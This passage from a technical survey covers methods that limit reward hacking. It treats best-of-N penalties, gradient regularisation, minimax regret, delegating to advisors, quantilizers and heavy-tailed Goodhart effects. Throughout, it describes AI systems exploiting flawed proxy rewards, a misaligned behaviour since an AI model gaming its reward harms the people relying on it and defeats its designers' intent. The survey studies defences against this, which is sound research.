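The last column gives the results of picking the most typical answer without using the reward model's score. On the two harder sets, this worked better than any method that used the score. Since the small network was trained only on school mathematics, this means the penalty carried over to other problems better than the reward model's score did.

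The main comparison is with plain best-of-N, not with the starting model. But at N = 1, plain best-of-N returns the model's own answer, so the starting accuracy can't be higher than the plain peak, apart from sampling noise. On school mathematics, the penalised score at N = 512 is above that peak, so it also beats the starting model. On the other two sets it is below the peak, so these figures don't settle whether it beats the starting model. The penalty alone does beat the starting model on the reasoning problems, and probably does on the harder mathematics. Yu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified linear setting, the penalised choice's shortfall from the best of the N answers becomes negligible, relative to that answer's reward, as N grows.

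They argue that limiting the whole distribution of answers, as Huang and colleagues proposed, is too cautious because it treats all unusual answers alike. That method kept accuracy from falling as N grew, but for most models it struggled to beat plain best-of-N at its best N. The penalty on individual answers allows larger gains but has no comparable guarantee outside the linear setting.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, steer training towards flatter regions of the expected proxy reward instead of tying the model to its starting point. They do this by subtracting a multiple of that reward's squared gradient. They reason that a faulty reward often has narrow peaks, where a small change in an answer changes the score a lot. True quality seldom changes so abruptly, so a narrow peak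 is probably a mistake.

Ackermann and colleagues prove part of this under the assumption that true reward changes only gradually between similar answers. Suppose similar answers differ by at most 0.1 in true reward, but 10% of the pairs the model produces are similar answers that differ by more than 2 on the proxy. The proxy's average log loss in predicting people's preferences is then at least 0.025 above the minimum. The proof that flat optima contain fewer such pairs assumes continuous actions, whereas language models produce discrete words. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the proxy can still be wrong in a flat region. For instance, a judge that slightly favours longer answers everywhere may produce no narrow peak.

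In their experiments, gradient regularisation did better than a KL penalty with human-feedback rewards, with rule-based rewards for mathematics, and with a language model as the judge. They also studied *reference resets*, which periodically replace the KL penalty's reference model with a more recent one. Resets led to flatter regions and a more accurate reward than a fixed reference did, and explicit regularisation improved on resets. These experiments compare training methods, so they don't establish that the trained model will do at least as well as the starting model. Resets weaken any such guarantee, because if each of ten stages may lose one point relative to its own reference, the final model may be ten points below the original.

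Two methods from earlier sections also differ in what they compare with. Lee and colleagues, who use the fact that an error shared by every answer is harmless, measure regret against the best available answer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compares with a trusted reference policy in its feedback and with the best policy in its theorem.

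## If several rewards are possible, which worst case should be minimised?

Most of the methods described so far optimise one proxy and try to limit the damage if it is wrong. Designers who have some idea of how it might be wrong can instead write down a set of rewards that they believe contains the true one, and look for a policy that does acceptably under all of them. The policy they find depends on what they count as acceptable.

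Suppose a city has to choose one traffic plan and doesn't know whether its residents care more about speed or about safety. The current plan is the baseline.

| Plan | Return if speed matters | Return if safety matters | Lowest return | Highest regret | Lowest improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| X | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −6 |
| Y | 20 | 9 | 9 | 9 | −7 |
| Z | 6 | 18 | 6 | 14 | 2 |

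Plan X has the best worst-case return, since it earns 10 either way. Plan Y has the smallest worst-case regret because it is the best plan for speed and 9 short of Z for safety. Plan Z has the best worst-case improvement because it beats the current plan by 2 in both cases. If safety matters, Y falls 7 below the current plan and X falls 6 below, so only Z is sure to do no worse than this baseline.

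Maximising the worst-case improvement over the baseline always guarantees doing no worse than the baseline if the true reward is in the set. The baseline's improvement over itself is zero under every reward, so the best worst-case improvement is at least zero. The same holds for the method that Petrik and colleagues use for a set of possible worlds.

All three criteria choose the policy that maximises

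min over R in the set of [J(π, R) − c(R)],

and they differ only in the reference value c(R). It is zero for worst return, the best achievable return under R for regret, and the baseline's return under R for improvement. If the baseline's regret were the same under every reward, minimising the worst regret and maximising the worst improvement would lead to the same policy. Here the current plan's regret is 16 for speed and 2 for safety, so they don't.

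With a reference value of zero, the choice depends on each reward's arbitrary zero point. Adding 10 to every return in the safety column changes nobody's preferences, but it raises Y's lowest return to 19, so Y is chosen instead of X. The added constant cancels in the other two criteria. Changing the units can still affect regret. For example, if every safety return doubles, Z has the smallest worst-case regret. But no change of units can make Z worse than the current plan.

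### Which catastrophes minimax regret avoids

Suppose plan Y would cause a terrible accident, so that its return is −1,000 if safety matters. Its worst regret is then 1,018, and minimising the worst regret (*minimax regret*) selects X instead. The city avoids the accident but may still get a return 6 below that of its current plan.

The identity between regret and improvement limits such losses. If M is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy achieves, then under any reward R in the set, the minimax-regret policy falls below the baseline by at most

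M − regret(π_b, R).

In the original table, M is 9 and the current plan's regret for safety is 2, so the loss is at most 7, which is what Y loses.

But M can be large. Suppose we add a plan W that earns 1,000 if speed matters and −900 if safety does. W's worst-case regret is 918, while every other plan's is now at least 990, because it would miss W's gain if speed matters. Minimax regret therefore selects W, which earns 916 less than the current plan if safety matters. The plan with the best worst-case improvement over the current plan is still Z. Minimax regret thus reliably avoids a catastrophe under one reward in the set only if no other reward in the set offers a gain of similar size.

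Randomising also weakens the protection. Without W, a city that could draw its plan by lot would minimise its worst expected regret by choosing the disastrous Y about once in 510 draws and X otherwise. At that frequency, Y's return of −1,000 contributes only about −2 to the average return. If the city instead maximised its worst improvement, it would still choose Z every time.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a scale for judging whether a loss of 7, say, is a catastrophe. The scale has two fixed points. One is the value if nobody deploys the agent. The other, *orthogonal value*, is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. In the building game Minecraft, for example, a world where the player had built a city might become random blocks or nothing but air. Performance is η-catastrophic if it has fallen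 at least a fraction η of the way from the no-agent value to the orthogonal value. In the paper's grid example, these values are about 7.8 and 0, so a performance of 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic.

Marklund and colleagues average over the possible rewards instead of taking the worst case. If speed and safety are equally likely, the original Y averages 14.5 and the current plan 10, so Y does no harm by their definition. With the accident, Y averages −490. A city that accepts this definition might still want a worst-case test, since the average doesn't show how the city would fare if safety is what matters.

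### Minimising regret by asking questions

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) starts from an upper and a lower bound on the reward of each action in each state. The method finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret and reports that regret. If the true reward lies within the bounds, no policy can beat the chosen one by more than this amount.

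The computation works like a game:

1. Find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret against a short list of possible rewards.
2. Search the whole set for the reward, and the rival policy, that make this policy look worst.
3. Add that reward to the list and repeat until the search finds nothing worse.

The search is slow because the optimal policy changes with the reward. Regan and Boutilier also give a faster approximation, whose average error was well under 10% in random problems. Worst return and worst improvement are easier to compute because their reference values don't require finding a new optimal policy for each reward.

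If the remaining regret is too large, the user answers yes-or-no questions of the form "is this reward at least b?" The method selects rewards whose bounds are far apart and that the chosen policy or its rival would often collect. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, when the total width of the bounds was still 68% of its starting value. In a server-allocation problem with 900 state–action pairs, regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the pairs.

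This helps people who find rewards hard to specify, because most of the details don't affect the choice of policy. But the simulated users answered every question according to the true reward, which real users may not do. A traffic manager who thinks only of average speed would guide the method to the best policy for average speed, even if the true reward also depends on other things.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies the same criterion to uncertainty about situations instead of rewards. *Goal misgeneralisation* means learning to pursue the wrong goal because it worked just as well in training. In one of the paper's tasks, a simulated mouse earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of the training mazes, a mouse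 that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 reward on average. Training may settle on this behaviour, and the mouse will then fail when the cheese is elsewhere.

An adversary that selects mazes with high regret will train the mouse on the ones where the cheese isn't in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the smallest worst-case regret is also within ε of the optimum on every mix of mazes. This is possible because a mouse that can see the maze can do the best thing in each one. Uncertainty about rewards usually rules out such a strong result. For example, no traffic plan is best for both speed and safety.

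Standard training on random mazes failed unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of them. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower rates. In a harder task with keys and chests, however, a regret-based method that poorly estimated the best possible return did worse than standard training.

Worst return can be a bad guide here. If some mazes have no route to the cheese, every policy has a worst return of zero, whether the mouse looks for cheese or ignores it. Regret is zero for every policy in an impossible maze, so such mazes don't affect the choice. This argument assumes that the reward is correct in the rare mazes, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in practice.

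### Doing no worse than an expert on every feature

In apprenticeship learning, a system learns by watching an expert. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) assume that the true reward is a weighted average of known features, such as speed and staying on the road, with weights that are unknown but not negative. Syed and Schapire look for the policy that improves most on the expert under the worst possible weights.

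For any policy, the worst weights put everything on the feature where its advantage over the expert is smallest. The learner therefore maximises its smallest advantage on any single feature. That maximum is at least zero, since the learner could copy the expert, and it is positive if some policy beats the expert on every feature at once. The algorithm finds the best policy for the current weights, raises the relative weights of the features on which that policy compares badly with the expert, and repeats. It then picks at random one of the policies it found.

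The learner has to estimate the expert's features from examples, so the guarantee has a margin of error and a probability of failure. For a given margin, the number of examples in the theorem grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. With a failure probability of 5%, going from 3 features to 1,000 multiplies that number by about 2.2.

In a driving simulator, Syed and Schapire used features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second, while the learner drove just as fast but had 0.5. Another expert drove slowly and deliberately hit cars and left the road. The learner trained on this expert drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. An earlier method, which tries to match the expert's features, copied both experts' faults.

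The gains come from knowing that each feature is good. Designers who are unsure whether a feature is good can list it and its negative as two features. But if they do this for every feature, the guaranteed gain falls to zero and the learner only imitates the expert. The reason is the same as in the earlier result that any gain under a reward R is a loss under 1 − R.

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, bring the worst-improvement criterion to offline learning. Given d rewards and records of the baseline's behaviour, they require

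Pr( J(π, R_k) ≥ J(π_b, R_k) − ζ for every k ) > 1 − δ.

The user also gives each reward a weight, used only to choose among the policies that pass this test. Suppose the two columns of the city's table are goals the city cares about equally. A test on the total alone would accept Y, which scores 29 against the current plan's 20, even though safety falls by 7. Only Z and the current plan pass on both goals.

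If a policy passes, its loss under any weighted average of the d rewards is also at most ζ. The user can therefore get the weights completely wrong without doing much harm, provided the right weights aren't negative. Adding rewards requires few extra records, because the error bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of d. But it makes the test harder to pass, since a policy that improves on the baseline under two rewards may be worse under a third.

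### Treating the proxy as evidence

Designers who have only a proxy need some way to get from it to a set of possible true rewards. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the proxy as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environment the designer had in mind. They assume that

P(proxy | true reward R) ∝ exp(β × true return of a robot that optimises the proxy in training),

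where β says how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose the designer wants a robot to reach a target and keep off the grass, and the training map contains no lava. Any penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour on that map, so the proxy reward gives no information about lava. A sample of likely true rewards will include some that penalise lava heavily, so a robot that plans for the worst reward in the sample goes round it. In the experiments, such robots entered lava much less often than robots that treated the proxy as the true reward. The same caution would also make them avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

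Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also needed a reference value, because worst-case planning gave arbitrary results without one. They tried three, and the one based on the behaviour that the proxy produced in training worked best. With this reference, the robot in effect maximises its worst-case improvement over a baseline.

They also got better results by letting the worst reward differ from step to step. Regan and Boutilier reject this for minimax regret because it gives the adversary too much power. It probably helped here because the robot had only a limited sample of rewards, and a single sampled reward would seldom contain the worst case for every type of ground.

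Planning for the worst reward can give an implausible one all the influence. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, therefore maximise

λ × (average over all rewards) + (1 − λ) × (average over the worst few per cent).

The averages can measure a policy's return or its improvement over a demonstrator. On a small grid, the demonstrator had crossed only white cells, so the penalty for red cells was unknown. With λ = 0, the policy based on return took a shortcut over a red cell, since white cells might be penalised too and a short route crosses fewer of them. The policy based on improvement avoided red cells because they were a risk the demonstrator hadn't taken. The penalty for white cells mattered less in this comparison, since the demonstrator had crossed them too.

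Brown and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety. They sampled 2,000 rewards and averaged over the worst 5%, or 100. A loss of 1,000 under one of these lowers the average by only 10, so gains under the others could outweigh it. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous tasks with unknown dynamics.

### Several reward models for one chatbot

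Developers of language models often get a set of rewards by training several reward models and combining their scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of doing this are special cases or approximations of one formula,

adjusted score = −β ln( average of e^(−score/β) ).

If eight of ten models score an answer at 1 and two score it at 0, the plain average is 0.8. The adjusted score is 0.70 at β = 1 and 0.16 at β = 0.1, and it approaches the lowest score, 0, as β shrinks. A popular shortcut subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. At β = 0.1 it gives −0.09, which is too pessimistic because no model scores the answer below 0.

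Taking the lowest score is a form of worst return, so the arbitrary zero is a problem here too. Adding a constant to all of one model's scores for a prompt doesn't change how that model ranks the answers, but it can change which model gives the lowest score.

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) uses worst-case improvement instead. In each round, the language model maximises its gain over the previous round's model under the least favourable reward model that still fits people's preferences. The paper proves that regret over K rounds grows like √K, up to logarithmic factors. However, if the true reward is not among the reward models considered in some round, the language model may get worse in that round, and the next round will use the worse model as its reference.

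*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) penalises changes from a reference model more heavily where the reward estimate is less certain. It proves that this makes the trained model less likely to do worse than the reference model. The proof assumes that the reward estimates are noisy, so it doesn't cover an error that all the reward models share.

### When every reward in the set omits the same thing

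Suppose plan Z sends lorries past the city's reservoir, and one of them will poison the water. Neither of the city's two rewards counts water quality. Z's worst-case improvement under these rewards is 2, the best in the table, but its true return is −1,000. If the city adds a reward equal to the safety reward minus the harm to the water, Z's worst-case improvement becomes −1,016 and the city keeps its current plan, but the city can add that reward only if someone thinks of water quality.

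Under Syed and Schapire's theorem, if the closest reward in the set is off by as much as ε in some state, the guarantee weakens by 2ε, with returns scaled as before. An error of 0.01 hardly matters, but omitting a disaster can make ε as large as the whole range of rewards. Even imitating an expert offers no protection if the learner matches only the listed features. For example, a learner can match an expert driver's speed, collisions and time on the road while taking a different route that passes the reservoir.

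A set of rewards can cover something its designers never thought of, as long as the system's measurements detect it and some reward in the set can depend on those measurements. In the harder experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the designer had forgotten lava, and the robot had 50 raw measurements of the ground but no lava detector. Lava gave different readings from dirt and grass, so some likely rewards penalised those readings, and the robot usually avoided the lava. The results were worse when a classifier first labelled every patch as dirt, grass or target. The paper adds that if the robot saw only the colours of the ground, the set probably wouldn't contain a good approximation of the true reward.

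Using several reward models helps only if they disagree about a bad answer. If ten models all give it a score of 1, the adjusted score is 1 whatever β is. Hahami and colleagues note that such models can fail in the same ways.

A larger set of possible rewards covers more omissions but leaves less room for a guaranteed improvement over the baseline. If the set contains every reward between 0 and 1, maximising the worst-case improvement means copying the baseline. No policy is similarly safe under minimax regret. A policy's regrets under R and 1 − R add up to the full range of returns under R, so at least one of them is half that range or more. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst policy, as in Everitt and colleagues' theorem about corrupted rewards.

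## Can either guarantee rule out a disaster that the reward omits?

Both guarantees concern expected returns, so neither rules out a disaster, even one that the reward counts. Suppose a chemical plant earns 60 a day, and a new procedure would earn 70 but bring a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of an explosion that costs 50,000. The new procedure's expected return is 65 a day, so a method for safe policy improvement may approve it. Over ten years, the small daily risk adds up to a 31% chance of at least one explosion.

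If the reward counts only output, the new procedure looks better than the baseline by 10 a day, however bad an explosion is. If the true reward subtracts a million for an explosion, the new procedure's expected return is −30, which is 90 below the baseline.

A single explosion can break a regret bound if its loss falls outside the range the bound assumes, as with the earlier machine that loses a million points per pull. If the range is widened to include the explosion, the UCB1 bound of 9,950 over a million rounds still allows losses worth 9,950 explosions. Even when regret grows more slowly than time, the number of explosions can keep growing while the average loss per round shrinks to zero. To make even one disaster unlikely, a learner has to keep the total expected loss from disasters small.

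### Why no learner can handle every trap

A *trap* is a state from which a good outcome can no longer be reached. Kosoy (2019) uses two small worlds in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* to show that traps rule out a general regret bound. In the first world, action a gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent keeps taking it, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second world, the two actions are swapped.

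A learner that doesn't know which world it is in has to guess its first action. If it takes a with probability p, its expected regret over T steps is about (1 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Over a million steps, a learner that tosses a coin has an expected regret of about 500,000 in either world. Later data can't reduce this regret, because the learner can identify the trap only by falling into it.

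A learner that sticks to an action it has found safe can still have linear regret. Suppose it has found that a gives a reward of 1 per step. In a third world, b leads to a state that gives 2 per step forever, so a learner that never tries b loses 1 per step. To have sublinear regret there, it must try b at some point, but in the first world a single try is fatal. Kosoy notes that algorithms with guarantees for tasks that restart tend to enter every trap they meet when the restarts are removed.

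Regret theory usually avoids the problem by assuming a finite diameter or regular restarts. A baseline guarantee is easier to meet, because a learner with records of a baseline that always took action a can keep taking it and do as well as the baseline in all three worlds. However, the learner will never learn whether b is better. Several researchers have tried to get that information from someone who already has it.

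### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy lets the learner hand over any action to an advisor, who acts in its place while the learner watches. The advisor must never enter a trap and, in every state, must take a best action with probability above some ε. This standard is low enough that an advisor who chooses at random can meet it in a bandit, which has no traps.

The learner begins with N hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. One of them is true. It then proceeds as follows:

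1. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in this state. If so, the action can't lead into a trap, and the learner takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs on everything it sees and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

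The bounds depend on the horizon H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. Regret against the best policy is of order H^(3/4), and the number of delegations is of order H^(1/4). For a horizon of 100 million steps, H^(3/4) is a million units of reward, or 1% of the most the learner could earn, and H^(1/4) is 100 delegations.

The factors that these orders leave out are large. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and ε = 0.1, they multiply the regret by at least 80 and the delegations by about 560, even if we ignore an unspecified constant. The theorem then allows the learner to lose about 80% of the possible reward and to delegate about 56,000 times. It shows that learning among traps is possible, but its bounds are too loose to reassure anyone running a real system.

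The reward also determines what counts as a trap. If the reward omits some harm, an advisor may occasionally cause that harm and still meet the standard. The learner takes only actions that the advisor might take, but it may take them much more often. If the learner always chooses an action that the advisor chooses 10% of the time, any harm from that action becomes ten times as common.

### Avoiding what has never happened

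*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) deals directly with harms that nobody has listed. The agent considers a countable list of world-models, which must include the true one, and a countable list of possible mentors, which must include the real one. The world needn't be a Markov decision process and may contain traps.

At each step, the agent selects its most probable world-models until their total probability exceeds β. It then finds the policy with the best worst-case return across these models. Next, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its beliefs and calculates the mentor's return under them. If that return exceeds the policy's worst-case return by more than a random margin, the mentor acts instead.

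Their safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened, such as the city's lorries poisoning its reservoir. With a suitable list of world-models and a high enough β, the designers can make the probability that the agent is the first to cause E as close to 0 as they like, though the mentor might still cause it first. The designers don't need to know how to describe E, as long as it belongs to a class of sufficiently simple events.

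Roughly, the argument works because the list contains a copy of the true model, altered to predict zero reward forever after E. Until E happens, the copy and the original make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour either. If the agent gives the copy 1% of its belief and β is 0.99, it can't leave the copy out, since the other models cover at most 99%. The agent therefore plans as if E might be ruinous. The same caution probably also stops it from causing harmless or valuable events that the mentor hasn't already caused.

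Cohen and Hutter also prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. These are limit results, so they can't be used to predict how many requests the agent will make along the way. They also compare the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current position, so an agent already in a trap could satisfy them. The other theorem provides the protection against traps. The agent is also an idealisation, because the computation is intractable in general.

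### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. In each round the agent faces a situation described by n numbers, and each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent's score is the product of these probabilities, which is its overall chance of survival. Ten thousand actions that are each 99.99% safe give a score of 37%. The agent can ask a mentor for help, and regret is the mentor's chance of surviving all the rounds minus the agent's. The aim is for regret to go to zero as the number of rounds T grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

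The analysis assumes that the mentor's advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent takes the action the mentor would take in a different situation, rather than the one the mentor would take in the current situation, this lowers the probability of survival by at most L times the distance between the two situations. Even under this assumption, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

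The proof divides situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and advice about one section doesn't help in the others. With L = 1, a million rounds and 10,000 sections, a wrong action has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing disaster. If the agent can ask for advice 1,000 times, it learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it acts wrongly in about 450,000 rounds and has about a 1 in 80,000 chance of surviving them all.

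The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that isn't too complex. In one version, the class has a finite VC dimension, which measures how many arbitrary patterns its policies can reproduce, and the situations aren't too concentrated. The agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to predict the mentor's action. If the mentor chose that action when asked about a situation within a set distance of the current one, the agent follows the prediction. Otherwise it asks for help.

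The learning algorithm keeps wrong predictions rare, and the distance rule limits the regret from each one, so total regret is at most L × distance × number of mistakes. With the right settings, total regret falls like T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of requests grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to logarithmic factors.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to decision processes with traps, infinitely many states and no restarts. A wrong action changes the probabilities of the next state, but similarity limits how much. The sum of these changes limits how far the agent's path can drift from the one the mentor would have taken. If the total drift is 0.01, the agent loses at most about 1% of the reward it could earn over the whole run. Regret relative to the mentor and the number of requests both grow like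 T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again up to logarithmic factors.

The number of requests for help grows sublinearly with the number of steps, but only just. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the agent asks for help in about 3% of steps if one number describes each situation, 10% for two numbers, 53% for ten and 93% for a hundred. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs to measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly.

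| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Finitely many possible worlds; an advisor who avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally | Regret to the optimum of order H^(3/4) | Order H^(1/4) |
| Cohen and Hutter | The true world and mentor are on the agent's lists | Value at least the mentor's in the limit; very probably never the first to cause a given event | Probability falls to zero, at no stated rate |
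| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Advice carries over to similar situations; mentor's policy from a known, simple class | Loss in the chance of survival falls like T^(−1/(2n+1)) | Order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | The same, with similarity applied to transitions | Regret to the mentor of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | The same order |

The 2025 result is a baseline guarantee, with the mentor as the baseline. The agent never sees a reward and learns only from the mentor's actions, so the bound holds for every reward between 0 and 1, including one that nobody has written down. If the mentor keeps poison out of the reservoir without mentioning it, the agent will very nearly do the same. But if the mentor is sure to cause a catastrophe sooner or later, matching the mentor's chance of survival gives little protection. And since the agent has no reward to pursue, it can't aim to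 do better than the mentor.

### Quantilizers and the 1/q bound

A system must depart somewhat from the baseline to beat it on a proxy, and its designer would like to know how much this can increase a harm the proxy omits. That question has a simple answer for the *quantilizer*, a method that Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed and that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer ranks the baseline's actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from these in proportion to how often the baseline takes them. It copies the baseline when q = 1 and, as q approaches zero, always takes the baseline action with the highest score.

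Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the guarantee. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the baseline and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. An action in the top fraction has Q(a) = D(a)/q, an action on the boundary has at most that, and every other action has Q(a) = 0. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for all actions. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

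expected cost = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a) = **(baseline's expected cost) / q**.

Even if nobody knows c, setting q = 0.1 keeps every harm that the reward omits to at most ten times its baseline level on average, and q = 0.01 keeps it to at most a hundred times. The quantilizer also takes only actions that the baseline sometimes takes. Taylor proved that, for a given limit on such harms, no other strategy achieves a higher proxy reward.

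The bound is a multiple of the baseline's disaster rate, so it is reassuring only if that rate is low enough. Suppose the baseline causes a disaster once in a million actions. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause disasters up to 100 times as often, or once in 10,000 actions. Over 10,000 independent actions, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1% for the baseline and up to 63% for the quantilizer. This worst case occurs only if all the disastrous actions rank in the top 1% on the proxy. If disasters are unrelated to the proxy, their rate stays at one in a million.

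The bound gives less protection against disasters that require several actions. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and the baseline takes each one independently 1% of the time. The baseline's disaster rate is again one in a million. But if each action ranks in the top 1% on the proxy, a quantilizer that chooses one action at a time will take all three with certainty. The bound holds for each action but not for the sequence. Applying the quantilizer to whole plans restores the bound and limits the disaster rate to 1 in 10,000. In a decision process, it is enough to keep the policy's share of time in each state-action pair to at most 1/q times the baseline's share. MIRI's summary lists poor behaviour in repeated games as a weakness of ordinary quantilizers.

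The cost must also never be negative. Suppose the reward omits both harms and benefits, and on average they cancel under the baseline. The quantilizer may keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey shows that if the omitted part averages −k under the baseline and never exceeds c, its average under the quantilizer can fall to

−k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

For q = 0.1 and k = 0.1, this is −1 if there are no omitted benefits and −10 if they can be as large as 1. If the omitted benefits can be arbitrarily large, only an exact copy of the baseline has any guarantee. If the omitted harm has a known limit while the benefits don't, either plain imitation or plain optimisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. So the method works best against omitted disasters when the harm could be enormous but the omitted benefits are small.

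Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with misleading proxies, such as rewarding a one-legged robot for leaning forward instead of moving forward. They did better than full optimisers on the true reward in all three tasks. One clearly beat imitation in the robot task, but they did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Those included video pinball, where the omitted part of the reward was never positive and theory suggested quantilizers would do best. But the tested quantilizers were neural networks imitating the best recorded runs, so they only approximated true quantilizers.

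### Choosing at random among good states

Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to their agent whose observed rewards may be corrupt. Instead of settling in the state with the highest observed reward, the agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is at least

1 − √(q/|S|),

where |S| is the number of states. Here q is the number of states that may be corrupt, not the fraction a quantilizer keeps.

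To see where the threshold comes from, call it δ. Under their assumption that good states are common, at least (1 − δ)|S| states have a true reward of δ or more. At most q states are corrupt, so the agent picks a corrupt one with a probability of at most q/((1 − δ)|S|), and otherwise earns at least δ. Its expected reward is therefore at least

δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|)).

A higher threshold raises the first factor but leaves fewer states to choose from, which lowers the second. The product is largest at the threshold above, where it equals (1 − √(q/|S|))².

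In the earlier example with ten states and two corrupt ones, the threshold is 0.55, so the agent picks among the five states with observed rewards from 0.6 to 1.0. Even if the top two have a true reward of 0, its expected reward is 0.42 and its regret is at most 0.58 per step. A maximising agent, which picks the state with the highest observed reward, would have a regret of 0.9. With 10,000 states and 100 corrupt ones, the threshold is 0.9 and the first agent's regret is at most 0.19, while the maximising agent's can be almost 1.

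This greatly improves the regret bound but doesn't make a disaster very unlikely. In the larger example, the agent may still have a nearly 10% chance of settling permanently in a corrupt state. A state picked at random has a 1% chance of being corrupt, and selecting from roughly the top tenth can multiply that chance by up to ten, as Taylor's bound allows.

### How cheaply a rare event becomes common

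Developers of language models rarely use quantilizers. Their usual KL penalty limits the average log-ratio of new to old probabilities instead of the largest ratio. For rare events the difference is huge. Raising an event's probability from one in a million to 10% has a KL divergence of

0.1 ln(0.1/0.000001) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.999999) ≈ 1.06

Dropping two thirds of ordinary behaviour gives about the same value as the first change, ln 3 ≈ 1.10 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms). The chi-squared divergence is about 10,000 for the first change and 2 for the second.

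In the next table, each limit is just high enough to let a policy drop half of the baseline's behaviour. The table shows how common a one-in-a-million disaster could become under that limit.

| What is limited | Limit | Highest disaster probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.69 | 6.8% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1 | 0.1% |
| Largest probability ratio (a quantilizer with q = ½) | 2 | 0.0002% |

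The chi-squared penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues derive for correlated proxies therefore restricts rare events much more than KL does, but it still allows the disaster to become a thousand times more likely. Only the limit on the ratio keeps the disaster about as rare as it was.

### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a proxy that is the sum of true utility and an error. The result depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If large errors make the proxy heavy-tailed under the original model, then for any proxy target, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

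In the proof, the new policy gives answers with a proxy reward above t with probability 10/t, which adds about 10 or more to the average proxy reward. If the original probability of such answers was 1/t³, then at t = 1,000 the new policy gives them 1% of the time and its KL divergence is 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, it gives them once in 100,000 answers and the divergence is 0.0003. The average proxy reward still rises by about 10 or more, but the KL penalty is almost zero. If the tail were exponential, with an original probability of e^(−t), the divergence would stay close to 10 however large t was.

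For this to apply to a language model, each action must have a predictable effect and the reward must depend only on the finished text. Both hold when a model writes a single answer, since each token only extends the text. The original model's average proxy reward must also be finite.

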